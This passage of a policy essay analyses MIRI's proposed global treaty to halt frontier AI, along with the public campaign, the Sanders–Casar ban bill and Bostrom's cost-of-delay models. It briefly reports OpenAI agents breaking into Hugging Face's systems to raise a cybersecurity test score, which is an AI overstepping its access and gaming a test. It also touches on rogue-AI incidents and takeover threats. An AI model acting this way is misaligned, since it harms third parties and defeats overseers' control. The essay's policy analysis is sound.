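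None of this proves that existing models are catastrophically dangerous, and Barnett doesn't say how much help with research would count as substantial. But the draft lets people run existing models without specifying a cutoff date or listing which models qualify. If governments had adopted it in October 2026, Astra would have counted as an existing model, and inspectors would have been looking mainly for forbidden training. Negotiators could fix this by listing the models that people may run. Governments could enforce the list while companies kept their best models on their own servers, but the list would do little about a model that somebody had stolen or published.

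### What governments could do now

Barnett makes five recommendations, none of which would halt AI development:

- Find existing stocks of AI chips and fight smuggling. New chips should report their location in order to work, and small buyers should mostly rent chips through the cloud.
- Keep chipmaking concentrated, by selling the necessary machines only to countries that are likely to accept inspections later.
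- Pay for research into monitoring chips, or require manufacturers to do it.
- Make developers report their models' abilities, any incidents and the chips they hold. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and place permanent inspectors inside companies.
- Have the United States and China share information about their data centers and their progress.

He says these measures would cost relatively little but doesn't estimate the cost. Some of them also work against each other. Moving small buyers to the cloud would make chips easier to track, but it would give more business to the largest technology companies, whose political influence is one of his fifteen pathways. China, which wants its own chip industry, would probably see the limits on chipmaking machines as hostile and could become less willing to share information as a result.

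The larger weakness is that governments could follow all five recommendations and still lose the ability to halt frontier AI development. The recommendations mainly protect control over hardware, where Barnett thinks governments could still recover from mistakes, and do nothing to slow the improvement of training methods. They would help governments notice that a company was about to train a dangerous model, but would not stop the company.

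### A window with no visible closing date

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or measure whether a model can start a dangerous chain of AI research. Because governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it, he concludes that they should act early.

A sceptical minister could object that this advice would be the same in any year. If nobody can measure how close governments are to losing the ability to halt, that loss could be decades away or could already have happened, and a warning that applies to both cases doesn't help anyone decide what to spend.

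This objection is weak against cheap preparations. A chip register would be useful whether governments lost the ability to halt AI development in two years or in ten, and it gets harder to compile as chips spread. The objection is much stronger against using Barnett's argument to justify a halt, because a halt would be expensive, so its timing matters, and the advice to act early is too vague to settle when to begin.

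Governments may be able to measure parts of the window in which a halt is still possible. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper on finding chips, suggests that every policy might have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer catch a training run. Governments can test how small a cluster their inspectors are able to find. They can't yet measure how many chips a dangerous run would need, but they could look for signs that the number is falling, for example by tracking the size of the largest distributed training run or the ability of open models that fit on an undeclared cluster. Barnett wants governments to require reports before they decide whether to stop anything, because the first sign that a company had trained a model able to automate AI research might appear only in its internal records.

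## The public campaign for a ban and its reception

Since 2024 MIRI has run a public campaign to create the political will that its proposal lacks. The campaign's central claim is that ASI would kill everyone.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, set out the plan in MIRI's 2024 communications strategy. She wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, but feared that legislators would bargain a strong law down until it no longer worked. She thought they would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. She also made a less dramatic request, asking governments and AI laboratories to install an off switch.

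Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to stick to ideas that politicians already took seriously. She declined for three reasons. Many other organisations already worked that way, and she said many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but softened the message in public. She also thought audiences could tell when somebody was manipulating them. Above all, she thought only the full message would persuade anyone to take measures as large as MIRI wanted. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term.

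Her main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. She hoped to reach the general public too, because elected officials want to please voters. She did not expect to convince most AI experts, but she wanted technical readers to hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

The communications team had only two people at the start of 2024, according to MIRI's recap of that year. Duleba planned to start with lasting material, including a new website, a short book and a detailed online reference. Interviews and social media would then direct people to it. The team would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It also wanted spokespeople other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already stretched.

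### The book and its endorsers

The short book came out on 16 September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call it an instant bestseller in their anniversary post, *One Year Closer*. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. The book's website answers objections at greater length and includes sample treaty text.

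MIRI's work in 2025 centred on the book. That winter it sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years, and a grant matched the first $1.6 million (MIRI, 2025). Potential donors asked for concrete outputs and budgets. Replying under MIRI's appeal, one defender said MIRI's record was a poor guide to its next projects because they would be unlike anything it had tried, except that the book had also been a new kind of project. Donors therefore had little basis for judging what another million dollars would achieve.

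The endorsements surprised MIRI. In MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a staff member says they had believed that few of the people who took the extinction threat seriously would endorse such a blunt title, but now thought this "much less true". That gives some support to Duleba's claim about hidden agreement, although a publisher's list of endorsements leaves out everyone who declined.

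Praise for the book did not always mean support for a ban. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, praised the writing and the argument, calling the book "clearly written and compelling". One scientist went further and wrote that humanity "can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us", but people who favour ordinary safety research would agree with that too. Yudkowsky and his co-authors also list praise from the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. The list covers an unusual political range, but it doesn't show how many of these people would accept inspectors in every large data center.

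According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence at the end of a public debate on AI that he hosted in the spring of 2026. Soares was on the panel.

### How reviewers and specialists responded

Much of the press coverage was about Yudkowsky himself. On 12 September 2025 The New York Times profiled him under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". The opening, which Currier (2025) reposted, compares him to a doomsday preacher and recalls that he once put the reporter's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%. The Decoder, a technology news site, described him as one of the most controversial figures in the AI debate, citing his calls for military strikes on rogue data centers. MIRI had wanted its public face to depend less on him, but the book made it depend on him more, at least at first.

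National security specialists were among the audiences Duleba had picked out. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, says that several security professionals and former Washington officials reacted well to advance copies. It also says that serving officials agreed with the authors' concerns but lacked the power to act without many more colleagues in the United States and abroad. These are the authors' own accounts of the conversations, and outsiders can't check them. The public response was cooler. In December 2025 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran Kraus's review under a headline saying that the case for doom rests on three unsettled questions.

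Inside AI safety, people such as Shlegeris and MacAskill tended to value the warning more than the proposal. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made a video about the argument, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, and listed critiques by MacAskill and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith below it, alongside the authors' own material. 80,000 Hours thus brought the argument to a new audience without asking viewers to accept all of it.

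AI companies mostly responded through individuals. Shortly before the book came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark featured MIRI's paper on the technical requirements for a halt in his newsletter, Import AI. He explained MIRI's perspective and noted that views on the subject varied.

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI's governance team) and his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, were hostile. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer. It responds to the book because Yudkowsky is the community's central figure. Duleba had wanted critics to examine MIRI's case critically, and the book gave them a text to work from. But it also let opponents treat the most extreme version of the case as the position of everyone who worries about AI.

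### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

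Someone could sign the Statement while supporting far less than MIRI wants. It does not include a limit on computation, a ban on research, or a plan for inspections or the use of force. A person who thinks superintelligence is 20 years away could sign it and still want companies to train larger models next year, which MIRI's draft would forbid.

The two proposals also differ on when a ban could end. Under the Statement, the public would have to want superintelligence before anyone could build it, even if scientists had solved alignment. MIRI's draft does not require public support.

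### What polls can show

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside the Statement. In the survey of about 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% said developers should never create superhuman AI, or should not create it until it is proven safe and controllable. About 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

The poll is good evidence that Americans are uneasy about superintelligence, but it can't show that most of them would support MIRI's treaty once they knew what it involved. Respondents did not have to weigh slower medical progress, foreign inspectors or the risk of war with a country that refused to stop, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety if they didn't have to consider such drawbacks. The poll's sponsor was also campaigning for a ban.

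People also worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with extinction. A 2026 poll by The Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Someone who opposes a data center over its water use might welcome a limit on chips but lose interest once the local project is cancelled.

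Politicians have already combined these concerns. Earlier in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed safety laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, supports the bill by quoting AI executives who had said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said so in January and Amodei in February.

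MIRI has moved in the same direction. In spring 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content. Its writers hope readers who come for those subjects will become more willing to listen to them about extinction. The warning is no softer than before, but MIRI's earlier strategy relied on the warning itself to get people's attention.

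### Legislators, films and marches

MIRI had more contact with legislators after the book came out. Stewart (2025) reported in December that Bourgon had testified about the race to superintelligence before a Canadian House of Commons committee. MIRI had also hired a former director for Pakistan at the White House National Security Council. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing.

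Sanders was the most important convert. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed him early in the year, and a two-minute clip of the meeting spread widely on Twitter, according to MIRI (2026). On 30 April he hosted an online forum on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. He told viewers that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat", and pointed to Cold War nuclear treaties as a model.

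MIRI also published an article in The Hill, a newspaper for people who work in and around Congress, calling on the US government to lead a global halt. In May it published a plain-language summary of the draft treaty. It promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others that features two MIRI staff members. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run, according to its makers. MIRI conceded that this was not a critical mass.

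Although MIRI's 2024 strategy ruled out organising protests, several staff members planned to attend a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, and Soares planned to speak. The organising group, Stop the AI Race, wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause frontier research if every other major laboratory did the same. A chief executive could make that promise without falling behind competitors, but it would have no effect until every major laboratory agreed, and it did not include the inspections MIRI thinks a halt needs.

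### Calls for a slower pace from inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

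On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

Their request resembles MIRI's off switch, so the switch had gained the support of some of the people best placed to build it. But the signatories did not ask anyone to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes a commentator who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Mowshowitz thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the statement's opponents want it to, and mainly fear a sudden and enormous acceleration.

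The signatories disagreed about how urgent this was. OpenAI said in its response, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that a slower pace would be needed "at some point in the future". Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

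Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). By early December Amodei had published a second part with five elements he wanted in AI legislation, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). None of these proposals is the halt MIRI wants, since evaluators can watch a company build a more powerful model without stopping it.

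MIRI saw the change of mood as an opportunity. In a post, "Meeting the moment", it said the global conversation about AI had begun. It cited the calls from executives and employees, the incidents with rogue AI, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. In a separate statement endorsed by MIRI's leaders, Scher wrote that policymakers had only recently learned of the danger.

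Soares was less patient with how Amodei described that danger. Amadori quotes his complaint that one of Amodei's posts was "softpedaling". By Soares's count, it had five large sections on subjects such as AI's benefits and the leadership of democracies, and a single line on losing control of AI. MIRI wants the companies' support for an off switch but thinks their leaders make the danger sound manageable.

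### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the details on 23 September. The bill would:

- ban superintelligence permanently;
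- pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- require the department's approval before anyone deploys an advanced system;
- shut down companies that break the ban, and imprison individuals for up to 20 years;
- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, supported by measures such as export controls.

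Part of the bill's definition of superintelligence closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty. That part covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The resemblance doesn't show that MIRI helped write the bill, since anyone could have read the draft.

The other part of the definition is much broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that this already describes a leading chatbot. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people in most domains. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited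 about medical breakthroughs, but the companies would want a clearer definition because violations could lead to prison.

The bill would also ban AI abilities considered warning signs of superintelligence, such as deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Unlike MIRI's limits on computation, a ban on abilities depends on tests that might come too late, although the pause would give some protection while it lasted.

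The table compares the main demands.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet; governments and companies would prepare to slow down | Not applicable |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and, for now, the most advanced AI in the United States | Never for superintelligence; once federal rules are ready for other advanced AI |
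| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research that advances general AI, worldwide | When it can proceed safely, possibly after decades |

Current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

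Some people who share the concern would not go as far. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

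The bill had little chance in a Congress under Republican control. Casar wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won both chambers in November. The day before he and Sanders published it, Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After the elections, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #193* that the new Congress was worried about AI. Worried legislators can still choose something much weaker than a ban.

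### Whether bluntness helped

The best evidence in MIRI's favour is that its researchers briefed Sanders before March and he held his forum on extinction in April, months before the Hugging Face attack made the danger front-page news. He was already interested in restraining AI companies, so the briefing may have changed his reasons more than his aims. Even so, he came to support a demand that hardly any American politician had taken up.

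Other activists have found the book useful. In *Today might be my last birthday*, one says that its endorsements make it easier to get officials to pay attention, but also credits Hinton's Nobel Prize and a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of scientists, neither of which was MIRI's doing. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate these risks, tested Yudkowsky's TIME article on readers, and one of its members told MIRI that the results were quite good. MIRI also cites a survey of the audience before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. People who attend such a talk are probably more open to persuasion than most voters, and neither test shows whether any change in opinion lasts.

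Some of MIRI's sympathisers thought its tone did harm. One found the TIME article unprofessional. They thought Bourgon had sounded grounded and reasonable on a Politico podcast, and hoped he could bring Yudkowsky closer to that style. Another argued that MIRI would be more credible if it cited many experts, because people see its beliefs as one man's. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that they were really not sure this would work better.

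In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz describes a backlash in the autumn of 2026, a campaign of personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety. He thinks it is meant to turn the subject into a partisan fight. The campaign mainly targeted effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the field, rather than MIRI's demand for a ban. Milder groups were therefore attacked too, so the backlash is only weak evidence that blunt language caused the hostility.

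MIRI's influence is difficult to separate from that of the AI systems themselves. Support for slowing down grew fastest after the July attack and Coxon's resignation, neither of which MIRI caused. The campaign may have mattered mainly because it had an explanation and a draft treaty ready when people started looking for them.

Blunt warnings about the danger also seem to have had different results from blunt calls for a halt. By September 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were warning of catastrophe under their own names, much as Duleba had hoped. But the statement backed by 1,200 of their colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive asked only for the ability to slow down.

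## What a halt would cost and how it would end

MIRI acknowledges that under its draft treaty the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. It gives no figure for any of these drawbacks in the main text of its report. The total would depend heavily on how long the halt lasted, and therefore on what would let governments end it.

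### The cost in money

People would keep the AI they already have but lose most of the improvements they expect. A law firm, for example, would keep its AI assistant but could no longer count on a much better one each year.

The hardware at stake in a halt would cost roughly $625 billion to replace, based on MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s and the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. This estimate is probably too high, since newer chips provide the same computing power for less money. The chips would also keep most of their value during a halt, because they could run existing models. Suppliers to frontier training would be hit harder. Surge AI, for example, could lose much of its market for training data. Shareholders might lose the most. If a halt cut NVIDIA's 2025 value of about $4 trillion in half, its shareholders would lose $2 trillion.

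These sums don't measure what society would lose. Owners have already paid for their chips, and a halt would not change that. A share price reflects expected profits, some of which would come at the expense of other companies or of workers. The engineers and power stations that serve AI could do other work. But revenue leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and the inventions that better AI might have produced.

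A fall in share prices could also do wider damage. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a pause might cause a recession and make people pessimistic. They might then see the world as a contest over fixed resources, which would increase conflict.

### The cost in lives

Bostrom's main concern is that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks an aligned ASI could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it could prevent all of these deaths, about 62 million people would die for each year it was delayed. He therefore rejects the comparison of building ASI to Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

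His first model compares launching ASI now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that an aligned ASI would lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That exceeds 40 years if *x* is below 97%. If ASI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

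MIRI does not propose to give up ASI forever, so Bostrom's models of delay are more relevant. In these, safety research lowers the risk while people wait, but some of them die before the launch. In his basic model, about 2.5% of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, another year of waiting lowers a 20% risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year and lose their 80% chance of a successful launch, an average loss of two points. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile when the risk is just under 20%.

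The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk if launched now | Best wait if research removes 10% of the risk a year | Best wait if it removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 of the world's eight billion people die each day, which is about 0.8% a year, a third of the rate in the model. The model's rate is too high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die several decades from now. At the actual rate, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 7%, so someone starting from a 20% risk would wait several years instead of eight months. The gap between the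 two rates shrinks for longer delays, because the people alive today will be older and will die at a higher rate.

### How long a halt the risk can justify

The same death rate gives a simple test for a halt of any length. If ASI would otherwise arrive today and prevent all deaths from then on, a halt would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least the amount in the last column. This assumption strongly favors the case against a halt.

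| Length of halt | Deaths during the halt | Necessary fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5 years | 310 million | 4 points |
| 10 years | 620 million | 8 points |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | 16 points |
| 50 years | 3.1 billion | 39 points |

If a halt would eliminate a 10% risk of extinction, it could last about 13 years before it led to more deaths than it prevented. If it would lower the risk from 50% to 10%, it could last about 50 years. On these assumptions, MIRI's argument from a 10% chance of extinction supports a fairly short halt much better than one of several decades. But if ASI would prevent only one death in ten, a 10% risk could justify a halt of more than a century.

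The calculation also ignores future generations, as Bostrom's models do on purpose. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so for anyone who counts them, a delay of a few decades matters much less. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this chance against the risk from AI. If other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and research again removes a tenth of the AI risk annually, a starting AI risk of 20% would justify waiting nearly 30 years, until that risk had fallen to about 1%.

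ASI might also protect people from some of those other threats, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to all the other risks combined. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Bostrom's decision to count only existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another replied that most people care far more about living relatives than about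 distant descendants, citing falling birth rates and how people spend their money.

Bostrom answered that he treats the narrow view as one part of a more plausible ethics, not as a complete one. His paper also says that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Even so, the models imply that a halt would harm some people more than others. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, while a healthy 20-year-old could wait decades and still benefit.

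### Whether monitoring would invite authoritarian rule

Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a halt could push the world towards totalitarianism. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, supports building the means to restrain AI. His main concerns are that international restraint would concentrate power and could unwisely give ground to authoritarian states.

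MIRI accepts that governments could abuse the treaty but thinks an uncontrolled race is far more dangerous. If a private company built an ASI that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and they might keep that power permanently. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon said that such an AI would probably give its controller a decisive advantage over everyone else. The controller might not need new weapons, because a superintelligence could be extremely good at strategy and persuasion.

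This reply assumes that the ASI obeys its makers, which MIRI considers unlikely. If MIRI is right about alignment, a race would probably end in extinction, and nobody would rule afterwards. The reply is therefore mainly for people who expect alignment to work. For them it is a strong argument, because they have to compare the powers of a treaty agency with those of whoever wins the race. But MIRI compares its treaty only with a race under minimal public oversight, and leaves out the possibility that a government could supervise its companies without halting them.

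MIRI suggests limiting abuse through shared control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency. These safeguards would matter more over time. At first, officials would mainly watch data centers and specialist researchers. If training methods kept improving despite the ban, governments might have to choose between monitoring home computers and letting the halt fail. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that keeping humanity at its present technical level forever would probably need "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities."

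Ending the halt would also bring back the problem of concentrated power. MIRI expects a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Whoever directed that project might gain much of the power that MIRI fears a company could gain, and the draft would initially put the United States and China in charge. They would have had years to design better controls, but MIRI says only that leaders "may also wish" to require a solution to problems such as the concentration of power.

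### Who could say that it is safe to resume

MIRI suggests four conditions for lifting the restrictions, though it leaves the details open to debate.

| Condition | What people could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An alignment field that has solved problems successfully for years | Whether its methods work on the models available during the halt | Whether they would work on a far more capable AI |
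| Consensus that the methods would align an ASI | What experts say | Which experts count, how many must agree and whether they are right |
| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI | Whether testers can steal models or get around the safeguards | Whether somebody already has a hidden copy |
| One cautious project that the whole world can monitor | Whether it exists and gives inspectors access | How much caution is enough |

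MIRI's own arguments imply that the first two conditions would be especially hard to certify. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in the most capable AI, as MIRI expects, years of success with weaker models would be limited evidence about ASI. Expert agreement might not help much either. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the book's website, says that people are not yet intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. It compares them to alchemists, who were often sure they had found a way to make gold.

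A gradual test would be more practical. The single project could train a slightly stronger model, check whether it behaved as the researchers had predicted, and stop if it did not. Without competitors, the project could spend much longer on each step, but it would still get only one attempt at the first AI capable of taking over.

Under the draft, the United States and China could raise the limits whenever both agreed, even if researchers had not met MIRI's conditions. Nobody would have to certify that the conditions had been met. Independent scientists could publish their own verdict, but the two governments could ignore it.

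### Making people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most promising way to meet the conditions is to make human researchers more intelligent. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they consider the alignment problem far beyond what people can do now, but not unsolvable. They hope for researchers one or two steps above Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might notice their own biases and stop believing in clever ideas that do not work. They cite Einstein as an example of how much intelligence can achieve, because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellites could confirm it.

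They prefer smarter humans to smarter AI because humans share the basic motives of other people. They still worry that a team of geniuses could seize power. To reduce that risk, they would choose visibly altruistic people, raise intelligence slowly and give the team a well-designed institution to work in.

The science of enhancing human intelligence is at an early stage. Yudkowsky and Soares are not biologists, but they report that several biotechnology researchers see promising approaches in the near term. They call the outcome "very uncertain" and mainly argue that the field deserves more money. Many genes each have a small influence on intelligence, so one approach, gene editing, would need to change a large number of them at once. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter says their company has found several new ways to make such editing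 more efficient. The claim is unverified, the commenter has a commercial interest, and making a person smarter would take much more than efficient editing.

The timescale depends on whether scientists enhance embryos or adults. The first people edited as embryos couldn't start work as researchers for more than 20 years. Enhancing adults would be quicker if it worked, but it would have to improve a brain that has already developed. The enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan is too slow to compete with a continuing race, so AI companies would have to shut down first.

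A plan that takes 25 years before the research begins would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 19 percentage points to break even on the simple test above. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and counts only people alive today would therefore have to reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk much higher, so for them the delay is clearly worthwhile. They also say that people who dislike human enhancement can still support a halt and argue about the next step later. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it would leave governments without an agreed plan for ending the halt. The commenter from the gene-editing company thought it would be unfortunate to win a pause when no one had "any game plan" for using the time.

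### Learning alignment without stronger models

The halt would also restrict what alignment researchers can study. Bostrom argues that until the first human-level AI exists, they cannot study the system that matters most. Once they have it, they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress at first, then slower gains as they run out of easier problems.

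MIRI answers, as it does to plans for automated alignment research, that a model capable enough to help a great deal is also more dangerous to create. Carlsmith thinks the most extreme shutdown proposals don't adequately address this problem, because they forbid AI work without making room for the alignment research that a halt is meant to allow. MIRI's exceptions for safety work partly answer this criticism, but they can't give researchers the stronger model that Bostrom wants them to examine.

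Research on existing models could undermine the halt. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* considers whether people might learn to design AI deliberately by studying how today's systems work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might help, but they expect researchers to first gain a partial understanding, enough to build much more efficient AI but not to align it. Even this kind of safety research would therefore need close monitoring under the treaty, although the halt depends on it.

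### A sudden jump when the limits end

Bostrom, Carlsmith and McAleese all warn about an overhang, the unused capacity that builds up during a pause. If chips and training methods kept improving while nobody could train large models, developers could use all the improvements at once when the limits ended. People would also have had no chance to get used to models of intermediate ability.

Suppose that a halt lasted ten years, that training methods improved by 50% a year despite the ban, as Rahman assumed, and that the world's stock of chips grew tenfold. When the halt ended, a developer with the same share of the chips as before could put nearly 600 times as much effective computation into a training run. Effective computation has been growing about 15-fold a year, because frontier computation has grown about fivefold and methods have improved roughly threefold. The increase after the halt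 would therefore equal between two and three years of progress at the old pace. AI would still be less advanced than without the halt, but the change would come much more abruptly.

In its report, MIRI replies to many objections, but not to the objection that AI capabilities could jump when a halt ends. The research ban and any cap on chip production would still make a jump smaller, and the agency could propose raising the limits in small steps. This would work only if the two governments kept control while development resumed. If the treaty collapsed, several developers might start large training runs in the same month.

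### A halt that collapses or never ends

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a halt to hold forever. They think somebody would eventually evade the ban or find much cheaper ways to build AI, so governments can only delay ASI. MIRI adds that leaders might one day fear a secret project so much that they consider cancelling the agreement and building ASI themselves.

An example from Carlsmith shows how suspicion could cause this even if nobody had cheated. Suppose a country believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds ASI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the country trusts its rival to wait, it has good reason to wait too, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. If it thinks its rival is already rushing, building ASI first is safer. Carlsmith uses the example to argue that cooperation is easier than people often assume, since neither side gains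 by breaking an agreement the other is keeping. But by the same logic, a false report of a secret data center could end the halt.

Bostrom fears the opposite, that a temporary halt could become permanent. Under a worldwide ban, no country could continue development and show that it was safe. He compares the officials in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the date for resuming arrived, they might find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if they were young and healthy enough to do so.

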